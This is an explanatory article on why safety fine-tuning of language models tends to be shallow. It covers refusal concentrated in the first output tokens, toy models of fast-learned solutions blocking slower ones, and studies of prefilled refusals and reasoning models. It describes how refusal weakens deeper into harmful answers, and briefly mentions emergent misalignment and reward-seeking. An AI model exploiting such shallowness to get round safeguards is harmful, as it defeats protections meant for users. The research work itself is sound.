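# Shallow safety fine-tuning as a fast-learned solution on top of pretraining

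## What safety fine-tuning is and what it means to call it shallow

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It comes after pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers who compared models before and after safety fine-tuning found much of the difference concentrated in the first words of the answer, small changes to the model's weights, and a few directions in its internal activity. They call such training shallow, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

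Safety fine-tuning may be shallow because the model quickly learns an easy way to produce refusals, and training stops before it learns a more thorough way that takes longer. This is a hypothesis, and there are serious alternatives.

### From predicting text to refusing a request

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, or penalty, at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.90 and about 3.0 when p is 0.05. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model.

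Given the request "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", a base model just continues the text. The continuation may be more questions in the style of a web forum, a method for getting in, or a scolding reply. Lambert (2025) gives a harmless example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

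Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on requests paired with good answers, in this case "Sorry, I can't help with that." Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, and gives "that" a probability of 0.90 after "Sorry, I can't help with". The loss is then 3.0 on "Sorry" and 0.1 on "that". Most of the training signal comes from the opening because the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun.

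Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works with comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the method famous by applying it to OpenAI's GPT-3. People look at two answers to the burglary question, the refusal and some practical advice, and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If it gives the refusal 2 and the advice −1, the standard formula puts the chance that a person prefers the refusal at 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 95%. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The quantity to maximize is

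average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model),

where KL is a measure of distance between distributions and β sets the strength of the pull.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training directly on the pairs can pursue the same objective. For each pair, DPO measures how much the tuned model has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to the reference model, subtracts the same measure for the advice, and trains the model to increase this margin. The training signal weakens as the margin grows, from half its maximum strength when the tuned model and reference are identical to about 5% of the maximum when the margin (scaled by β) reaches 3.

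The same derivation gives the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model refuses the burglary question 5% of the time and otherwise gives the advice, then with the reward gap of 3 from above, the optimum refuses only about half the time at β = 1 and more than 95% of the time at β = 0.5. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. A model can therefore reach the optimum and still closely resemble its starting point, so that resemblance is not by itself a sign of unfinished training.

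Safety fine-tuning is a small part of the modern training recipe that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented in full in *Olmo 3*. The recipe has up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, two shorter stages that complete the base model, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining count. Safety examples are only part of that data. In the Olmo 3 mix reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of the 150,000 preference pairs. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning takes a fast-growing share of computing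 power, but the large runs he describes are for reasoning and coding.

Safety fine-tuning works, at least on ordinary tests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench collection to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. An automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the instruction-following version, the rate was 3.0%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it somewhat, and it was 3.9% at the end of reinforcement learning. SFT, the simplest stage, therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Even the base model gave no substantive harmful help on most of these requests, though the rate alone cannot distinguish refusals from rambling.

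### Measuring the change

The usual yardstick for outputs is KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)].

Go back to the first token of the answer to the burglary question and lump the options into three:

| First token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| anything else | 0.35 | 0.04 |

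The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 2.67. In the other direction it is 3.07, so the order matters and KL is not a distance in the everyday sense. At the end of the refusal, the base model gives "that" a probability of 0.90, "this" 0.08 and the rest 0.02, while the tuned model gives them 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so the divergence is 0.004. The value also depends on the text used for the comparison. Along a refusal, the two models' predictions soon become similar, since both models can finish one. A harmful answer is a harder test, because a thoroughly safe model's predictions should keep differing from the base model's at every step.

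Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output, with a long list at each layer and token position. If the list had only two entries, and harmful requests produced (3, 1) on average while harmless ones produced (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), an arrow along the first axis. Researchers call such a difference the refusal direction when it strongly influences whether a real model refuses.

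Weights sit in matrices that turn one list of activations into the next. A weight update is the matrix after training minus the matrix before, and its size, sparsity and rank are separate properties. For example, an update with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) turns the input (1, 2) into (0.5, 1) and the input (2, −1) into (0, 0). Its output is always a multiple of (1, 2), so its rank is 1. An update with rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) has rank 2, because its output can point in any direction of the plane. But this second update is smaller, with a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 0.14 against 0.5, and it is also sparser, since half of its entries are zero.

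Exact rank is also very sensitive to noise. In practice, even a trace of noise gives a matrix full rank. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch an input of length one. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) has rank 2, but its stable rank is only 1.01 because one direction dominates.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

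The best-known meaning of "shallow" refers to output positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. "Shallow alignment" without a qualifier has this meaning.

Shallowness is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer at positions 20 to 100, well past the opening. Even the baseline training lowered their log-probability by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely (using natural logarithms). A staged curriculum raised the average drop to 9.0. The largest change can also come after the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model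 to write an assessment before committing to a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

Other researchers use "shallow" to mean that the weight change is small or has low rank. In a third usage, it means that refusal depends on a few directions in the activations, so moving the activations along them makes refusal stronger or weaker. Sometimes the word just means easy to reverse. Latif and colleagues, for instance, describe shallow alignment as alignment that post-training can remove, and cite earlier work by Qi for this description.

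These properties often occur in the same models, but one kind of shallowness does not mathematically imply another. A transformer, the standard design for language models, applies the same weight matrices at every token position, so a rank-1 update can alter the whole response, and a large, full-rank update may affect only the first word.

Fine-tuning can change few weights without the update being low-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning and DPO change only a small share of the weights in every layer, but that these sparse updates are full-rank.

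A low-rank update can still have a broad effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained models to write insecure code and checked whether they began to misbehave on unrelated questions. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns an added update of limited rank. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the rank-1 update produced the broadest misbehavior, and the effect fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. One interpretation in the paper is that a rank-1 update is too limited to learn something specific to insecure code, so it draws on a broad tendency already present from pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such peak, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

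A model can also continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain the information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a strong internal signal of harmfulness persists far into a response. The signal is clear at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, when these are inserted partway through the response, but it barely appears at the tokens the model generates.

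Easy reversal fits least well of the four because it depends on the training that comes next. The tuned model in the table gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, so a later training example that begins with "Sure" produces a loss of 4.6 on that word. This is larger than the base model's loss on the refusal ever was, and a large loss drives fast change. The more firmly a model refuses, the more strongly contrary examples affect it at first. Quick reversal may therefore be weak evidence of how thorough the original change was.

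In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that localized components in particular models support the idea that some refusal behavior is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". Refusal is one of several safe behaviors, so finding the components that control it does not show what else the training changed.

### A claim in three parts

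The explanation from speed needs three things to be true together.

Safety training has to reach a fast solution, a way of lowering the loss that optimization finds in few steps. The obvious candidate is to make the model more likely to begin its response with "Sorry". The rest of the refusal would then follow from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began.

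There must also be a slow solution, which lowers the same loss on the same data but takes many more training steps to form. For example, a model might learn to detect at any position that its answer has turned harmful, and stop. The slow solution must also be asymptotically preferred, meaning that training would favor it if continued indefinitely.

And training has to stop before the slow solution forms.

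Almost all of the familiar evidence concerns the claim that safety fine-tuning learns a fast solution. If training found an easy solution, we would expect changes concentrated in the first tokens, small weight changes and a refusal direction. Even for this claim the support is partial, because measurements on a finished model show where the change ended up, not how quickly it got there. Measuring speed requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

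There is much less evidence for the slow solution. Showing that some other training produces a deeper change is not enough. If researchers add recovery examples, in which a response begins badly and then turns to a refusal, the deeper change may simply reflect the new data. The KL penalty in RLHF is a further difficulty because it trains the model to stay close to the reference model. Reinforcement learning may favor nearby solutions even without a penalty. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the many solutions that score well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on those near the starting model. If that also holds for safety training, training could settle on a nearby solution no matter how long it ran.

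Testing whether training stops too early would require longer runs of the same training. In Olmo 3, the unsafe rate was no lower after two further stages than after SFT, but those stages used different data and objectives, so the result cannot settle the question.

The rival explanations predict that more training steps would change little. Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary safety training has no notion of depth. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops a related idea, in which training moves only the first few tokens onto a refusal and the model completes it by staying consistent with that opening. If the objective never rewards anything deeper, longer training will not produce it. Repetitive data would have a similar effect, because ten thousand refusals that open with the same words keep teaching the same opening. Or pretraining may already supply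 nearly everything a refusal needs, so that only a small change is required. This idea is related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mostly selects a style for knowledge the model already has.

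## How a quickly learned solution holds back a slower one

Every part of a neural network learns from the same remaining error. If one part removes most of that error early, the other parts learn more slowly, even if they share no weights with it, because little error is left to learn from. The speed explanation of shallow safety training relies on this effect, called explaining away, which can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

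### Two paths to one answer

The model below is an illustration and does not describe any real network. A system must choose the right one of two answers. It computes a number z, called a logit, and gives the right answer the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% at z = 0 and 99.3% at z = 5. Two parts of the system add up to the logit:

z = a + b, with loss = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

Both parts start at zero. Part a has a learning rate of 1 and part b a learning rate of 0.01. Gradient descent changes each part in proportion to its learning rate and to the slope of the loss, which is 1/(1 + e^z), the probability still on the wrong answer:

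da/dt = 1/(1 + e^z) and db/dt = 0.01/(1 + e^z).

The sum of the two gives dz/dt = 1.01/(1 + e^z). Multiplying both sides by (1 + e^z) and integrating from zero gives

t = (z + e^z − 1)/1.01.

Since a always grows 100 times as fast as b, b is always z/101. The last column of the table shows the value b would have reached in the same time if a had stayed at zero.

| Time t | Logit z | Loss | Fast part a | Slow part b | b without a |
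|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 151 | 5 | 0.007 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 21,800 | 10 | 0.00005 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 5.4 |

At first the fast part makes almost no difference to the slow one. By t = 151, it has cut the learning signal to about one seventy-fifth of its starting strength, which leaves the slow part almost nothing to correct. At that point b is 0.05, but it would be 0.63 without the fast part. It reaches only 0.10 by t = 21,800, about 145 times as long.

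Whether weight decay eventually favors the slow part, b, depends on why b is slow. Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero, which amounts to penalizing the sum of their squares. Suppose each part multiplies an input by a weight, and b's input is ten times weaker. The gradient on b's weight is then ten times smaller, and each unit of that weight moves the output a tenth as much, so b learns a hundred times more slowly. To produce an output of 5 alone, a needs a weight of 5, or 25 when squared, while b needs a weight of 50, or 2,500 when squared. The mixture with the smallest penalty splits the output 100 to 1 in favor of a, which is the split that gradient descent has already reached. In a linear model like this, the faster part also has the smaller penalty, so weight decay does not reverse the order.

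(The result does depend on the setup. If the two learning rates were just optimizer settings and the penalty fell on a and b directly, weight decay would slowly pull the two parts toward equality. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, evens out step sizes and would narrow the split here to about 10 to 1. Neither change puts b ahead.)

A slow path can take over only if it eventually produces the same output with a smaller sum of squared weights than the fast path. A path with more than one layer can start slowly and still do this. If we replace b with a product u × v, where both weights start at 0.01, the product at first grows 5,000 times more slowly than the direct path, because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, which is tiny. But the product can output 5 with u = v = √5, a sum of squares of 10, while the direct path needs 25. The sum of squares for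 a total output of 5 is smallest when the direct path contributes 1 and the product contributes 4.

On its own, the product reaches an output of 1 at about t = 10. Alongside the direct path, it takes until about t = 150. At t = 50, the loss is already below 0.02 and the product supplies about 5% of the output, so anyone who stopped there would reasonably conclude that the system had learned only the direct path. The product matches the direct path near t = 5,700, even without weight decay, but by then the loss is around 0.00002.

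### Memorizing a label or looking it up

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found this kind of competition in a small transformer and worked out the equations for it. Their training set had K items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. The model saw 100 labeled items, then one of them again without its label, and had to supply the label.

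The model can do this in two ways. It can memorize the label of every item in the training set, or it can find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. Copying is a form of in-context learning, which means using information in the input without changing the weights. Only copying works on new items, so testing the model on new items shows which strategy it has learned.

The transformer had one attention layer, which can compare items in the sequence, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that can store labels. Nguyen and Reddy simplified it by assuming that the MLP does all the memorizing, the attention layer does all the lookup, and their two logits add up, just as a and b do above. Two numbers describe the lookup. β sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item: with 100 items in the sequence, the match gets 1% of the attention at β = 0 and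 about 92% at β = 7. The other number, w, sets how much the copied label counts toward the answer. Early in training they follow

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β,

where N is the number of labeled items in the sequence and c₂ is a correction between 0 and 1. Each number speeds up the growth of the other, so lookup barely improves for a long time and then forms abruptly.

Memorization slows lookup by lowering c₁, the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. c₁ starts near 0.5. If the MLP has memorized every item to a logit of 5, c₁ is 0.007 and lookup develops 75 times more slowly. Lookup contributes too little early on to slow memorization, but once it has formed, it slows memorization drastically, by a factor of e^(−w).

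Whether lookup forms at all depends on the total of c₁ over the whole of training. In the two-path example that total has no limit, so the slow part keeps growing. For this MLP, Nguyen and Reddy measured a finite total, which grew roughly as K^0.7. Lookup needs a fixed amount of signal to form, so it never appears when there are too few items, because the model finishes memorizing before the total reaches that amount. The switch came at around 10,000 items. The MLP had room to memorize far more than that, but above the threshold it memorized too slowly to prevent lookup from forming.

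The equations lead to predictions that could distinguish this explanation from limited capacity, which would have been the more natural guess. The threshold should grow with sequence length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41 in the original transformer, without the simplifying assumptions. Near the threshold, chance differences in the starting weights should decide whether a model learns lookup. Among about 250 runs with 9,666 items, some learned it fairly early and others never did, with few in between.

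A small regularity in the data also helped runs learn lookup. When labels are random, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one in the sequence, which pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence equal numbers of each label, many more runs failed to learn lookup.

### Solutions that fade

Lookup can also disappear after it has formed. In the simplified model, this happens when weight decay acts on w but not on the MLP; without decay on w, lookup stays. The loss with decay is roughly c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2, where c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize and λ is the strength of the decay. This loss is lowest when we^w = c₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, that gives a w of about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and 0.09 when c₃ is 0.0001. As the MLP slowly memorizes more, lookup reduces the loss by less, and weight decay shrinks w.

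The slow solution that wins here is memorization, which is less general than the fast one. So the solution favored in the limit isn't necessarily the one we would call deeper.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already seen lookup fade in larger models. They trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters, again with a task that memorization or lookup could solve. Lookup appeared and later gave way to memorization while the training loss kept falling. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier work in the same setting had stopped after 500,000, before lookup peaked. Lookup faded more slowly when there were more character classes, but making the models deeper did not reliably preserve it for longer.

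In these experiments, weight decay made the lookup solution persist, which seems to be the opposite of what the simplified model predicts. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single decay setting for a whole large network affects its sub-circuits in ways that are hard to separate. That is plausible, but it also means that knowing a large model was trained with weight decay isn't enough to predict which solution it will end up with.

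The two strategies can also combine. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer whose final strategy was a hybrid. The model had learned each character's label in training, but output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. The researchers distinguished the strategies by swapping the labels of two characters. A model using lookup outputs the swapped label, while one using the hybrid outputs the label it learned in training.

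They then took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced each one's second layer with the final one. For checkpoints after the initial phase, this hardly changed the models' behavior. Both strategies used the same second layer, and the change from lookup to the hybrid had happened in the first layer.

The shared layer explains why lookup appeared at all. On data that only lookup could solve, a model that started from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the finished second layer from the earlier run learned quickly. So as the slower strategy formed, it produced a layer that the faster one needed. But when the researchers trained a model on data that only the hybrid could solve, its second layer supported lookup only if they took it from between roughly 10 and 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies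 did not bring lookup back. The researchers call this mixture of help and competition "coopetition".

Their mathematical model of it multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so that training can lower the loss by improving either one:

loss = (lookup error + μ) × hybrid error + a penalty for using both.

If μ is above zero, lookup can never bring the loss all the way down, and the hybrid eventually replaces it. Lookup stays when μ is zero, because it then does as well as the hybrid and is learned faster. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching image in the sequence identical to the image the model was asked about, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made lookup easier, and it persisted. Lookup also showed no sign of fading within the run in a 12-layer model.

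This counts against the idea that safety training only needs more time. If a quickly learned solution does as well on the training data as a slower one, training longer on that data gives the slower one no advantage.

### Grokking and the cost of a solution

Grokking is the best-known case of a better solution arriving late. A small network learns its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones, and then, much later, starts getting the new ones right. In the 2023 experiments on fading lookup, the general solution came first, which Singh and colleagues pointed out is in a sense the opposite of grokking.

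In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the late change to a difference in efficiency. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The general solution, like the product path above, forms more slowly than memorization but is more efficient. Once both exist, weight decay shifts the output toward the general solution.

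Memorizing becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while a general rule stays equally efficient. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is the more efficient solution. To test this, Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Its accuracy on new examples collapsed, as they had predicted, and they named this effect "ungrokking".

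This threshold resembles the one at 10,000 items but has a different cause. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold depends on which strategy forms first, so a different starting point can change the result. Varma and colleagues' threshold depends on which strategy is more efficient in the end, and a network can cross it in either direction if training lasts long enough. More steps of safety training could therefore help if the deeper solution is more efficient but slower to form, but they would do little if the quick solution is the more efficient one or has already left little training signal.

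### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect through sampling, because the model learns only from answers it writes. Suppose 5% of its answers are quick refusals, 0.05% are more thorough safe responses, and the rest are unsafe. Both kinds of safe answer earn a reward of 1, and unsafe answers earn 0. In the simplest dynamics, the replicator equation, each kind of answer grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Since both kinds of safe answer earn the same reward, the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1. Training ends with 99% quick refusals and 1% thorough responses, and learning stops because every answer earns the same reward.

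Real updates can be worse for the rare answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this type for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The change in an answer's probability depends on its current probability and on the rewards of all the other answers, to the extent that updates for those answers also change this one's probability. Updates can therefore make a correct but less general strategy less likely, and the model drifts toward strategies that other updates support. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" behavior in a toy model and considers how it depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins.

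The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, generalizes this to any trait of a model's answers. Its simplest form sets the rate of change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If 1% of answers have a trait and score 0.5 higher than the others, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.005. If half the answers have the trait, the covariance is 0.125, about 25 times as large. If none do, it is zero, however much the trait would have raised the reward.

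*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small policy stored as a table. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A thorough way of handling harmful requests could therefore spread without being directly rewarded, and so could the habit of opening with "Sorry".

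The experiment used GRPO, a method that has the model write several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. If a trait appears in 1% of answers, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example of it. If all eight answers are refusals with the same score, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that group's rewards.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) attempts a general theory. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a general strategy that is very rare at the start can still dominate if the training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is, the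 more diversity it needs.

Applied to safety, this suggests that varied training could favor a general way of recognizing harm over a stock opening that suits one kind of request. But that effect would come from changing the data, so repetitive data would explain it at least as well as learning speed. The general strategy may also be unwelcome, as with reward-seeking, the concern of both works, in which a model aims at whatever its grader will score highly.

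Reinforcement learning can also move on from a simple solution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each simple policy still missed some of the cheese, which left room for the next one to improve.

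### What a takeover in safety training would need

The most demanding condition in the cheese example is that a quick refusal has to leave some loss that a deeper solution could remove, or some reward that it could gain. A deeper solution can't remove all leftover loss. If half the refusals in a dataset begin with "Sorry" and half with "I can't", the loss on the first word cannot fall below 0.69 however well the model understands harm. Learning to stop partway through a harmful answer also doesn't reduce the loss on examples that contain only clean refusals, where the later words may carry very little signal anyway.

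The deeper solution would also have to incur a smaller penalty under the training actually used, or perform better at the task. In the toy models, weight decay pulls the weights toward their starting point, which is at or near zero. In fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay still pulls the weights toward zero, but they start at their pretrained values, so the penalty does not measure how much fine-tuning has changed them. In RLHF, the KL penalty measures change in the model's outputs. Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities on the training prompts receive the same KL penalty and reward, so the objective does not favor the deeper model, even if only that model would recover from a bad start to an answer.

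Pretraining may change how quickly each solution is learned. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, the time needed to learn lookup falls exponentially as the starting value of β rises, so raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 cuts that time by a factor of about 2.7. A base model may already contain much of what deeper refusal would use, in which case the supposedly slow solution might not be slow. The slow solution might also share parts with the quick one, as the two strategies did in the two-layer transformer. Early safety training could then either help the slow solution develop or lock the shared parts into a form it can't use.

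Even if all of this favored a deeper solution, training would still have to run long enough to reach it, and the toy tasks don't show how long that would take for a language model. In the toy tasks, researchers also knew both strategies in advance and had a test to distinguish them at every checkpoint, which safety training lacks. Until someone makes comparable measurements during safety training, the idea that a quickly learned refusal is holding back a deeper one remains an analogy.

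## Why safety training mostly changes the first output tokens

Most of the evidence on shallow alignment comes from comparing finished chat models with their base models. Qi and colleagues named the effect in a comparison of two small open chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, and their base models. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful.

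Both chat models usually refused with the same few opening words. The Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then began the base models' answers with openings like these and let the models write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
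|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat models' rates were 0% and 2.1%, so a five-word opening brought the base models to about the same level. The base models completed the refusal because they predict each token to fit the text before it. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured benefit just by making such openings more likely.

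To find out whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used another model to generate a harmful answer to each request. They then calculated the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the base model's at every position in those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models' predictions were close to those of the base models, which had never had safety training.

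A fixed opening doesn't teach the model when to refuse. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested one on the newer Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for another method. A judge accepted 99.0% of the answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 74.5% of those from SORRY-Bench, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 29.0% on one test set and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another. Safety training has to teach the model which requests call for the opening. A change in the first few tokens is weak evidence of how much the model had to learn to do that, because choosing those tokens may depend on a good deal of computation over the request.

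### What newer models show

The same pattern appears in later models, though less starkly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI and found a divergence from the base model of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. The late value is more than a quarter of the early one, so the safety-trained model had not fully reverted to the base model. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that newer models, including gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, also become less likely to refuse the further they are into a harmful response.

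Divergence measures every change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which a student model differed most from the teacher it was learning safety from. Tokens that mattered for safety, such as those that name a risk or change the answer's direction, made up 29.0% of these tokens and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The rest was mostly style. A divergence of 0.5 late in an answer could therefore be a remaining effect of safety training or a preference for different punctuation.

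This explanation is harder to apply to reasoning models, because their first output token begins a long stretch of reasoning and the answer comes much later. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) compared three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds of model had partly similar refusal-related activity while processing a harmful request. At the first generated token, this activity dropped sharply in the reasoning models, though the size of the drop varied widely. On a normalized scale, it was 189% for the Llama-based 8B model, 100% for the Qwen-based 14B model and only 20% for the Qwen-based 7B model.

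When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning start with the word "Safety", harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based 7B model. Longer openings, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better. Without a forced opening, these models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, so the usual first word doesn't decide the outcome. The drop may well come from training on reasoning examples that start this way rather than from safety training.

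The weak point can also be at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on the model's activations to estimate at each token how close it was to refusing. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate fell steeply as the reasoning ended. In Phi and Qwen3-thinking, which do better on safety tests, it fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

Some safety training changes more than the first tokens, and any explanation of shallow alignment has to allow for this. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. Their divergence from the base model stayed high across the whole response on safety data but was low on general data, so a new writing format probably doesn't fully explain the change.

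Qi and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary safety training has no notion of depth, which they attribute to how the training data are produced. People who write examples for SFT don't naturally write an answer that starts by helping and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad beginnings from which it could learn to recover. Three later works try to express this kind of reasoning mathematically, but they identify different causes and make conflicting predictions about what more training would do.

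### Where an answer becomes harmful

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, asks how much each token contributes to the harmfulness of the whole answer. Suppose a function Harm(y) gives every complete answer y a score from 0 to 1. Let h_t be the expected score once the first t tokens are in place and the model writes the rest:

h_t = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, y_t].

Before the first token, h₀ is just the average harm of the model's answers. If the model then writes "Sorry", h₁ drops to nearly zero, and if it writes "Sure", h₁ goes up. Averaged over all the tokens the model might write next, these moves cancel, because h_{t−1} was already the average of the possible values of h_t. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Writing Δ_t for the move h_t − h_{t−1}, we get

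Harm(y) = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

Moves at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of harm is the sum over positions of the average squared move, I_t = E[Δ_t²]. Young calls I_t the harm information at position t. It measures how much the choice of token t affects the outcome.

Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses, which it does with probability 0.5. If it doesn't refuse, the second token makes the answer harmful with probability 0.9, so h₀ = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The first token changes this probability to either 0 or 0.9, a change of 0.45 either way, so I₁ = 0.45² = 0.2025. The second token matters only in the half of cases where the model doesn't refuse. The variance in those cases is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so I₂ = 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. I₁ and I₂ add up to 0.2475, which is the variance of an event with probability 0.45.

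If training raises the refusal rate to 0.99 and leaves the second choice unchanged, I₂ falls to 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, a fiftieth of its earlier value. Out of a thousand sampled answers, on average ten reach the second choice, and only one of those ten is harmless.

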